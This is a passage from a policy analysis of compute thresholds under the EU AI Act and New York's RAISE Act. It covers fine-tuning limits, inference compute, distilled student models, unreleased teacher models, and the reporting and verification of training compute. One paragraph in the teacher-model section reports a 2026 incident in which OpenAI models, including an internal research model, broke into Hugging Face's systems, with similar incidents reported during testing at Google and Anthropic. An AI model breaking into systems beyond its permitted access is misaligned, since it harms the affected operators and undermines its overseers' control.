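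The figure comes from the 2% fall in test loss that they treat as the smallest detectable improvement. A fall of that size is two standard deviations, enough to be 95% sure that the model has improved. By their scaling law, the compute has to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is a 14.4% increase, which they rounded up to 15%. By the same formula, the EU's one-third limit corresponds to a 4% fall in loss.

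The derivation is weaker than it looks because it leaves out the floor in the Chinchilla equation. Near 10^25 FLOP, only about 0.16 of the total loss of 1.85 lies above that floor. Lowering the total by 2% would mean cutting the portion above the floor by almost a quarter, which takes nearly six times the compute. Using 15% more compute would lower the total by only about 0.2%, too little to detect. The 15% limit may still be sensible as a policy choice, but it is not a measured threshold.

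Pistillo and Villalobos also write that models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would then fall within the American threshold of 10^26. This can't be right, because adding 15% to such a model's compute brings it to only about 1.7 × 10^25. For an extra 15% to reach the threshold, the model must have been trained with at least 10^26 ÷ 1.15, or about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. They may have confused the model's original training compute with the amount of fine-tuning, since 15% of 10^26 is 1.5 × 10^25. The mistake doesn't weaken their argument that regulators could enforce the rule, because even fewer developers have models near the correct figure.

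### Small amounts of training, large gains

Both limits assume that a modest amount of later training makes a modest difference, which isn't always true. The table gives three counterexamples: two reasoning models described by Epoch AI, and UL2R, a technique cited by Pistillo and Villalobos that briefly continues training on a different mix of tasks.

| Case | Later training, as a share of pre-training | Reported gain | Over 15%? | Over a third? |
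|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2R | 0.1% to 1% | Drastic improvement on practical tasks | No | No |
| OpenAI's o1, compared with GPT-4o | Probably under 10% | From 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions | No | No |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | About 20% | From 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics contest | Yes | No |

None of these would exceed the EU's limit. An unrelated company that gave DeepSeek's base model the same training as R1-Zero would not have become a provider under the Commission's indicator.

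Epoch AI concludes that the sum of pre-training and later training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. If OpenAI had spent o1's extra compute on more pre-training, GPT-4o would barely have improved. Two models trained with the same total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore differ widely in capability, depending on how much went into reasoning. A future model could stay well below a threshold and still outperform the models that legislators had in mind.

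The o1 comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the compute figures are guesses and part of the gain came from giving o1 more computing time before it answered, not from the training itself. Some researchers also argue that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. That matters less for regulation than for the science of training, because an ability poses little risk until someone can use it.

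The imbalance may also shrink. A sensible developer moves compute into reasoning training until another FLOP would be equally useful in either stage. Once developers reach that point, total compute would again be a fair way to rank their models, but each FLOP would produce more capability than before, so a fixed threshold would be too high. Epoch AI doubts that regulators could fix this just by updating the number, because nobody yet understands how the different kinds of training interact. It would still use compute to choose which models to examine, alongside tests of what they can do.

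Later training can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a 2026 law-journal article, Hacker and Holweg imagine an organization that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the Act's duties applied only to original providers, nobody would have to assess the resulting chatbot, because the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning and the chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act. They argue that the law should treat some modifiers as providers, and propose a test that combines a compute limit with a check on whether the modification creates or increases risks. The Commission's guidelines leave room for this, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make a modifier a provider. But the Commission's indicator for such a change, one-third of the compute, wouldn't detect a case like this.

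### Compute spent on answering

A model also uses compute each time it answers, and neither the EU nor the American threshold counts that. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can often make up for training with about 100 times less. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP might then match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per answer can make up for training with 1,000 to 10,000 times less.

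The developer has to buy this extra compute for every answer. A 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. At 100 times that much compute per answer, 50 million answers take 10^24 FLOP, as much as the whole training run in this example. The method is therefore expensive for a popular chatbot but affordable for a few important questions. The expense gives little protection against misuse, because someone who wants to cause harm may need only a few answers.

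Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take this compute into account, but it would be hard to add to a training total. A provider has to make its estimate before training begins, when it can't know how much compute customers will let the model use on each answer. A provider that releases the weights may never find out. Tools cause a similar problem. Epoch AI points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gives a model access to outside tools and makes it much better at programming with no further training.

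The EU can partly address this through designation, because the Commission can consider a model's tools and autonomy when deciding whether a model below the threshold belongs in the class. Most models that benefit from long thinking have also had reasoning training, which does count. If a provider later trains the model on its own long answers, the compute used to generate them would probably count too, because the answers would be private synthetic data.

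### Why not count everything?

The simplest way to close these gaps would be to give each version of a model one compute total that includes all its training, whoever did it, and to apply the duties to whoever trained it last. This would badly hurt small companies. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and released the weights. A company that fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of its own documents would become responsible for a systemic-risk model after adding about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a millionth of the total and about 17 hours' work for one H100 chip.

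Many companies modify existing models. In late 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, of which over 80,000 were modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Regulators could not supervise all these companies, and most of the modifications don't affect systemic risk. The European Commission says it set a high limit for this reason, so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without becoming providers.

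Small companies far below the one-third threshold can still face restrictions through their model licenses. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, suggests that model providers put audit rights, documentation requirements and limits on fine-tuning into their licenses, and make customers cover any fines they cause. Providers of open models have less freedom to impose these terms, because a license that restricts modification may no longer count as open source under the guidelines. The provider could then lose its exemption from some documentation duties.

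*Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the duties manageable for companies that do become providers of an ordinary model. The systemic-risk duties are much heavier, and Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler ways for small firms to comply while keeping them liable for any harm.

A rule with two conditions would avoid most of the burden. A modifier would take on systemic-risk duties if the model's total training compute, from all developers combined, exceeded 10^25 FLOP and the modifier had itself added a substantial amount, say more than 15% of the compute used before. In the chain of modifiers, C would meet both conditions. The company that fine-tuned Llama on its own documents would fall far short of the second. At €30 million per 10^25 FLOP, adding 15% more compute to a model near the threshold costs around €4 million, which few small companies would spend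 on one modification.

Such a rule would need a record of how much compute each version had used, and a company modifying a model can't add up figures that earlier developers never published. The rule would also miss o1's reasoning training and the hate-speech chatbot, because the amount of compute isn't what makes them different from ordinary fine-tuning. Regulators can find such changes only by testing what the modified model does.

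## Does a model distilled from a designated model escape designation?

Distillation trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher), which can pass on much of what the teacher has learned without copying any weights. Under the EU's counting rules, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. A student can therefore be far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if its teacher is far above it. Such a student usually isn't classified automatically, but the Commission can still designate it individually.

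### How a student learns

In the simplest version, the developer has the teacher answer a large set of questions, often showing its working. The developer throws out bad answers, such as mathematics solutions that end in the wrong number, and trains the student on the rest. This makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. With reinforcement learning, the student might need thousands of failed attempts to find a method that the teacher's answer shows.

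A developer that holds the teacher's weights can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a probability. Ordinary text shows the student only the word the author chose, such as "sofa". The teacher might give "sofa" 50%, "couch" 30% and "ceiling" almost nothing, so the student learns more from the same sentence. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher rates them word by word.

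### How much compute it saves

Pistillo and Villalobos collected the early measurements, mostly from before 2025. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones while using 60% less compute. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the model it was distilled from, and Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos concluded that distillation could cut the compute needed for a comparable model by up to about a factor of ten.

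That conclusion combines two kinds of evidence. The 60% figure, a factor of 2.5, comes from comparing models that perform equally well. The factor of ten comes largely from comparing the sizes of students and teachers, which aren't necessarily equally capable; Orca, for instance, still trailed GPT-4.

In 2025, developers reported large reductions in the compute needed for reasoning training. Alibaba's Qwen3 technical report compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on a model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and the model scored 68% on a 2024 mathematics contest, while distillation took 1,800 chip-hours and the model scored 74%. DeepSeek made a similar comparison with a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47% on the same contest after reinforcement learning and 73% after training on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's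 larger R1 model.

These savings apply only to the later stage of training, since the models had already been pre-trained. *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. If a developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training is generally better. A developer would therefore rarely train a teacher just to get one student under a threshold, and would more likely use a teacher it already has or someone else's.

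### What counts towards the student's total

The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 400 billion parameters for each token. It generates a trillion tokens of private training data for a student with 30 billion parameters, which trains on 15 trillion tokens in all.

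| Computation | FLOP | Does it count for the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 2.7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 0.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
| The student's total | 3.5 × 10^24 | |

The student's training compute is about a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the systemic-risk class. If the teacher's training counted too, the total would be 5.35 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold. Generating more data would hardly change the outcome, because the teacher would have to generate about 9 trillion tokens before the student reached the threshold.

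The result can be different if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. To supply them for the whole training text, the teacher must process all 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds the threshold even before the student's training is counted. The guidelines exempt the compute used to train a teacher but not the compute used to run it, so the compute used to run it probably counts under the general rule on compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Two students of the same size, with the same teacher, could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of the training method.

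Providers also don't have to count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. The European Commission's reason is that such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That is a good reason to exempt a developer that downloads the data, but the guidelines also exempt the provider that generated it, which knows where it came from. Suppose training a student took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and generating its data took another 0.8 × 10^24. The provider would count 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP if it kept the data private, but only 9.5 × 10^24 if it published the data. Publishing would also give the data to competitors, so few providers would do it for this reason alone. The Commission could close the gap by limiting the exemption to data that someone else generated.

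A smaller ambiguity concerns discarded synthetic data. The compute used to generate discarded samples counts towards the total, but a provider need not count the compute for a failed experiment in generating synthetic data if it discards the results. A provider that discards a large batch could describe it as discarded samples or as a failed experiment.

### When the teacher's own provider makes the student

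The lifecycle rule, which treats all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, might bring some students into the class regardless of their compute. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a student counts as a later version of a systemic-risk model, its provider already has the extra duties for it.

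If the student starts from the teacher's weights, the compute used to train the teacher counts toward the student's total. Some developers remove part of a large model and use distillation to repair the damage. The smaller model then contains weights from the larger one, so the rule on reused weights applies. In the example, that would add the teacher's 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A student that starts from random weights is a harder case. Under the guidelines, a model's life starts with a pre-training run, described as the foundational run that builds its general capabilities. A student trained on 15 trillion tokens has arguably had its own such run, which would make it a new model. The Commission could reply that the student's development is "downstream" of the teacher's pre-training, because the student depends on what the teacher learned during it.

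The exemption for teacher compute slightly supports treating the student as a new model. It applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the European Commission evidently expected some teachers and students to be separate models. If every student were the same model as its provider's teacher, the exemption would do little for providers that distill their own systemic-risk models. But the wording doesn't settle which students are separate models, and the Commission decides that case by case.

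The lifecycle rule and the one-third rule don't cover a student made by a rival company, because a company that trains new weights on another model's answers is neither working for the teacher's provider nor modifying the teacher. The same student could therefore belong to the systemic-risk class if the teacher's provider made it, but not if a rival did.

### Teachers that are never sold

Meta said in April 2025 that it had distilled Llama 4 Maverick, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, from Behemoth, an unreleased model that was still in training and uses 288 billion. Meta presented this as a way to make a better small model, but the same arrangement could hide the more capable model from regulators.

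Pistillo and Villalobos call a teacher model "incognito" if its developer trains it above the threshold, never puts it on the market and sells only a student below the threshold. They note that whether this strategy works depends on how thoroughly authorities verify compute reports and whether they look for models that developers use only internally.

The answer also depends on whether the AI Act covers the teacher, since the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place them on the EU market. Selling access to a model clearly counts as placing it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines add that using a model only internally can also count, if that use is essential to something the company offers to others or affects people's rights in the EU. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide from the law firm Weil, reads this narrowly, telling companies that the Act generally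 doesn't apply to models they use only internally, apart from those two exceptions.

Whether making a student fits the first exception is debatable. The teacher may have been essential, since the student is a product for third parties and might not exist in the same form without it. But customers can use the finished student even if its developer deletes the teacher. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a developer could say that its teacher is one of these.

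Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the wider question open and gives the arguments on both sides. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union", but for models it refers only to placing them on the market. A developer that runs its teacher entirely in the United States could also argue that it isn't using the teacher in the Union.

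However, the Act lists the risk of models "training other models" among the systemic risks it is meant to address. Pistillo concludes that internal deployment arguably falls under the Act unless the developer built and uses the model solely for scientific research and development. On that reading, the exception would be hard to apply to a teacher model that produces training data for a commercial chatbot, because the teacher also serves a commercial purpose.

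The question became more pressing in 2026. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, describes a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Google and Anthropic reported similar incidents during testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend. These incidents didn't involve distillation, but they show that a model can do harm before it goes on sale.

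Bringing the teacher under the Act wouldn't automatically bring in the student, whose own total would still be 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. But it could make the student easier to find. Pistillo notes that providers that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, agree to describe how they have used each systemic-risk model, including to develop other models.

### New York's deleted clause

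New York's legislature wrote a rule for distilled models and then removed it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

The bill defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a much weaker model would have been exempt. The clause also covered only models distilled from one that had itself passed the compute and cost tests, so a model distilled from another distilled model would have been exempt too.

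The $5 million minimum would have become less effective as compute got cheaper. Suppose a developer distilled the 30-billion-parameter student from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. At $30 million per 10^25 FLOP, the student's training would cost about $8 million, enough for the clause to apply. At $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, it would cost $2.7 million, and the clause would not apply. The main duties also fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so the clause would not have covered a small company that distilled a rival's model.

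Governor Hochul signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), confirms that the amendment removed the distillation clause. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now defines a frontier model only by its compute. As in California, the compute total includes a developer's later modifications to an earlier model, but a student model with new weights isn't a modification of its teacher.

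The amended law is stricter about teacher models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never sells the model. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. From 1 January 2027, New York's law will therefore cover a large developer's unreleased teacher above 10^26 operations but not a student below that threshold. Cooley notes that the new state office that will enforce the law can consider additional reporting requirements. The office could use that power to ask developers about distillation.

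### When outsiders make the student

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The advisory also lists the American models each company targeted, according to Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

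The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They complain that these companies used it without permission and made it the core of their development strategy, which saved them time and money.

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

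The two governments disagree about the evidence and about whether the practice is wrong. Neither position establishes how much the student models gained. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs, but according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole.

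Even if all the accusations are true, they don't show that the companies were gaming a designation threshold, because the companies had an obvious commercial reason to distill better models anyway. But distillation has the same effect on their compute totals whatever the motive. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models the agencies say benefited, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

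Generating the teacher's outputs adds almost nothing to the student's compute count. Generating 100 billion tokens with a teacher that uses 400 billion parameters per token would take 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold. An EU rule that counts the compute behind synthetic data therefore does little to detect a student whose developer chose a small number of very useful examples.

An outsider would also struggle to calculate even that amount. It knows how many tokens it received, but usually not how many parameters the teacher used to generate them. If the number is between 100 billion and 1 trillion, generating a trillion tokens takes between 0.2 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The 30-billion-parameter student's total would then be between 2.9 and 4.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. For a student trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total could fall on either side of the threshold, so its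 provider might not know whether it has to notify the Commission.

The outsider knows even less about how much compute went into training the teacher. The European Commission's guidelines provide fallback figures for a company that modifies a model without knowing its training compute, but none for a company that distills one. If the rules required an outsider to add the teacher's compute, it would often have to guess the amount.

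### Are students weaker and safer?

Many students are weaker than their teachers, which is a good reason not to treat the two alike. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 73% on the mathematics contest, compared with 80% for R1, and 62% on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, compared with 72% for R1. The gap may be larger on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a student clearly behind its teacher may not belong in the systemic-risk class, especially if newer models have already overtaken the teacher.

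The student isn't necessarily safer than its teacher. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training includes suitable examples, and a developer that wants the teacher's programming skills may not collect any. But a careful developer can leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, so that the student is less able to answer questions about them than its teacher.

Smaller models are also easier to spread. At two bytes per parameter, a student with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes, so it fits on a single 80-gigabyte H100 chip, while the teacher would need many. If the developer publishes the student's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer can't take the weights back. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes a model's reach as well as the harm it might do, so a weaker model that many more people can run doesn't necessarily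 pose less systemic risk.

### Inherit, multiply or test

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that the student take on the duties whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or that the threshold for students be lowered in line with the compute that distillation saves. With their factor of ten, the EU threshold for students would be 10^24 FLOP, which has the same effect as multiplying the student's own compute total by ten. The Commission could also test students and designate those that are capable enough.

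The table applies these options to the 30-billion-parameter student and to a tiny student with 1 billion parameters, which could run on a phone. Training the tiny student on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The table leaves out the small amount of teacher output this student needs.

| Remedy | 30-billion-parameter student | 1-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Inherit the teacher's status | In the class | In the class |
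| Multiply compute by 2.5 | 8.8 × 10^24, outside | 3 × 10^22, outside |
| Multiply compute by 10 | 3.5 × 10^25, in the class | 1.2 × 10^23, outside |
| Test the student | Depends on the results | Almost certainly outside |

An advantage of inheritance is that a student's developer doesn't need to know the teacher's compute. The developer could check whether the teacher is on the Commission's list of systemic-risk models, once that list is public. But the rule would put the phone model in the same class as its teacher, even though the phone model was trained with too little compute to meet the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model. It would also miss students of a very capable teacher trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

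An inheritance rule would also need to set a minimum amount of distillation. The public web contains a lot of text written by AI models, so a developer can train on a designated model's outputs without knowing it. If any amount were enough, nearly every new language model might inherit designation from an older one.

A multiplier avoids the phone-model problem, but nobody knows the right number. Pistillo and Villalobos's evidence supports two factors, and the larger student would be designated under one but not the other. How much compute distillation saves depends on the student's size, the amount of training and the skill in question, and Busbridge and colleagues' results imply that the saving shrinks as the student gets more compute. A fixed multiplier would therefore overestimate some students' capabilities and underestimate others'.

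Testing measures a model's capabilities directly, and the Act already allows for it. A student model that matches the most advanced models formally has "high-impact capabilities", however little compute it used. But under the European Commission's guidelines, its provider has to notify the Commission only if the model crosses the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a systemic-risk model. Otherwise, the Commission has to find the model before it can test it.

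The teacher's status would be a better reason to test the student than to classify it. The rules could require a provider to tell the Commission when it deliberately distills a listed model into a student above, say, 10^24 FLOP, and to submit test results comparing the two. The extra duties would apply only if the student came close to the most advanced models. New York's deleted clause similarly combined a minimum cost with a comparison of capabilities.

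Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organizations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024. There are surely more now, but far fewer than fine-tune small models. A company that distilled a rival's model in breach of its terms would have a strong reason not to report it, so the Commission would also need to test unusually capable models whose providers don't declare a teacher model.

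## How accurately must training compute be reported, and who can check it?

Each provider calculates its own training compute, and the Commission normally sees the figure only if the provider concludes that its model crosses the threshold. A provider that believes the total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and reports 0.9 × 10^25 is lying. A provider could also arrive at 0.9 × 10^25 without lying, by relying on one permitted method when another gives 1.1 × 10^25. An outsider sees the same number in both cases.

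Choosing a favourable estimate also has almost no downside for a developer, because it can still train the model it planned. Actually shrinking the training run would make the model slightly weaker.

### One run, two estimates

The formula 6 × P × D counts the arithmetic that a model needs. A provider can instead start from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Chips fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%.

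Suppose a developer trains the 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100 chips for 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each, the chips could perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time.

| Method | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hardware, assuming 35% utilisation | 0.875 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, assuming 45% utilisation | 1.125 × 10^25 |
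| 6 × P × D | 0.9 × 10^25 |

Both utilisation figures are ordinary, and the threshold corresponds to exactly 40% utilisation. Before training starts, the developer can only predict whether the run will cross the threshold, though it can predict better if it has trained a similar model on the same chips.

The 6 × P × D figure implies a utilisation of 36%, but this doesn't by itself confirm the lower estimate, because the two methods aren't always independent. Engineers usually measure utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by the operations each token should need. If the developer puts that measurement into the hardware formula, the result is just 6 × P × D again. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if the utilisation comes from another source, such as activity counters on the chips.

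Those counters can overstate the total because they include repeated work that the European Commission's guidelines exempt. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole first pass through the model, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The counters would then record 1.2 × 10^25 operations for a run that counts as 0.9 × 10^25 under the guidelines. Even with a perfect meter on every chip, a regulator would still need to know how much of the work was recalculation.

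The simple formula, by contrast, underestimates compute because it leaves out the work of relating each word to the other words in a long text. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 by a more detailed one, about 7% more. The same correction would raise the hypothetical run's total from 0.9 × 10^25 to 0.96 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues also compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Those developers volunteered their data, so the gap may differ for a developer with a reason to prefer a low number.

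The study proposes that providers report both estimates and that regulators use an average. It specifies the geometric mean in its main text but the harmonic mean in its annex. For estimates of 0.9 × 10^25 and 1.125 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and the harmonic mean is exactly 10^25, which isn't. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, and its guidelines let the provider choose either estimation method.

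An assumed utilisation can be very misleading, as a worked example in the European Commission's guidelines shows. The developer of an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters reported 370,000 chip-hours, from which the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. For 6 × P × D (where P is parameters and D is training tokens) to give the same figure, the model would have to have been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the examples. More likely, the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the chip-hours include other work.

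### What the 30% margin allows

Under the guidelines, a provider may use any method if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A report of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore consistent with a true total from 0.56 to 1.04 × 10^25.

| Reported (FLOP) | Possible true total (FLOP) | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × 10^25 | 0.49 to 0.91 × 10^25 | No |
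| 0.8 × 10^25 | 0.56 to 1.04 × 10^25 | Possibly |
| 0.95 × 10^25 | 0.67 to 1.24 × 10^25 | Possibly |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Possibly |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Yes |

When reported training compute is between about 0.77 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold, and the provider doesn't notify the Commission. Reported figures from the threshold up to about 1.43 × 10^25 are also uncertain, but the provider has to notify, so the Commission at least knows about the model.

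Even with the 30% margin, the legal threshold remains 10^25 FLOP, because Article 51 refers to the compute that went into the model, not the provider's estimate. If the true total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes the model has high-impact capabilities, whatever the provider reported.

The margin matters more for deciding whether a provider is at fault, because the Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches. A provider that recorded an honest estimate of 0.8 × 10^25 before training would be hard to call negligent if the total later turned out to be 1.04 × 10^25. A provider that already had the better figure and reported the lower one because it was within 30% would have a much weaker defence. The European Commission justifies the margin on the grounds that precise estimates are difficult, particularly before training ends, and that reason wouldn't apply to this provider.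 The current wording doesn't plainly forbid reporting the lower figure, but a requirement to report the provider's central estimate would.

That justification also weakens as the run goes on, since providers must keep tracking their compute after the first estimate. By the end, a provider knows how many tokens the model was trained on and how long the chips ran, yet the guidelines set no smaller margin for a finished model. Erben and colleagues suggest notifying in stages, first when the developer allocates the compute, then in more detail when training ends, and again when the model is final.

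Under the guidelines, providers should document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty in the result. The notification can be short, but it should give the total to two significant figures and describe how the provider reached it, including any approximations. Erben and colleagues wanted the notification to include the number and type of chips, the training time, the expected utilisation and the model's basic design, so that the Commission could redo the calculation. As the guidelines stand, the Commission may have to ask for some of these inputs.

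A provider below the threshold sends no notification, but the Act requires it to keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute, training time and energy use, which the AI Office can ask to see. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption depends on a compute figure that the exempt provider doesn't have to document. But anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, which gives one of the two variables in the 6 × P × D calculation.

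Erben and colleagues argue that training compute doesn't need to be reported very precisely, because compute thresholds distinguish models that differ by a factor of ten. They are right that a 20% difference matters little for risk, but it will matter a great deal to providers near the threshold, because only those over it have to test, secure and report on their models.

### What a provider may leave out

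The European Commission's general rule is that all compute contributing to a model's capabilities counts, but the exceptions often depend on what the developer did with the results.

| Activity | Left out | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | Tests that only measure it | Generating test answers that later become private training data |
| Trial runs | Runs that only teach the engineers something | Runs whose weights go into the final model |
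| Reward models | Training them | Probably, running them to score the main model's attempts |

The exception for tests covers evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This is reasonable because a provider shouldn't move closer to the threshold by testing its model more thoroughly. But if red-teamers have the model write 100,000 harmful answers and the developer then trains it on corrected versions, the compute used to write those answers has both tested the model and helped produce training data. The guidelines exempt "purely diagnostic" work, and the word "purely" suggests that this compute counts toward the threshold.

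Failed experiments raise a similar question. Suppose the hypothetical run becomes unstable, and the developer discards the last five days of training and resumes from an earlier saved version. Those days used about 0.16 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP if they are counted and 0.9 × 10^25 if they are not.

The guidelines don't mention this case. The discarded steps changed the model's parameters, but none of those changes remain in the final model, and the engineers kept only what they learned. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out discarded branches of training, which seems the better reading. But a provider using the hardware formula would have to subtract the five days, and a regulator who looked only at the chip-hours would think the provider had underreported.

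Ordinary chip failures matter much less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered utilisation in Llama 3's training by only about 1%.

The study also proposes letting providers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that add up to less than 20% of the total. That would save paperwork, but a provider with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out almost 0.24 × 10^25 and end up below the threshold. The guidelines contain no such allowance.

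An inspector doesn't have to accept the developer's label for an activity. The compute used for an "experiment" generally counts if its weights became part of the final model, or if the final model trained on its privately held outputs. Training logs and saved versions of the model would show either. Compute used for teacher models and synthetic data is harder to trace, because it may belong to another company.

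### What an outsider can check

Cloud suppliers have the best independent records. Their bills show how many chips a customer rented, of what type and for how long, which gives three of the four numbers in the hardware formula. For the hypothetical run, those three multiply to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The fourth number is utilisation, and a range of 20% to 60% would put the true total between 0.5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25, so the bills alone can't show whether the model is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues think suppliers could narrow the range with data on traffic between chips, much of which suppliers already collect, but the researchers did not test how accurate the result would be. If a developer owns its data centre, no outside supplier has records to check.

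Power use has the same weakness. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running for 29 days use up to 4.9 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. An electricity bill can therefore show that a developer used twice as many chips as it claimed, but it is much less useful for judging how efficiently the chips worked.

Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters, using company announcements, compulsory reports or, in suspicious cases, satellite images. The register would show who can train a large model, but not whether a particular model is over the threshold, because the biggest companies have far more capacity than they need to cross it. Meta announced in 2024 that it was building up to 350,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours.

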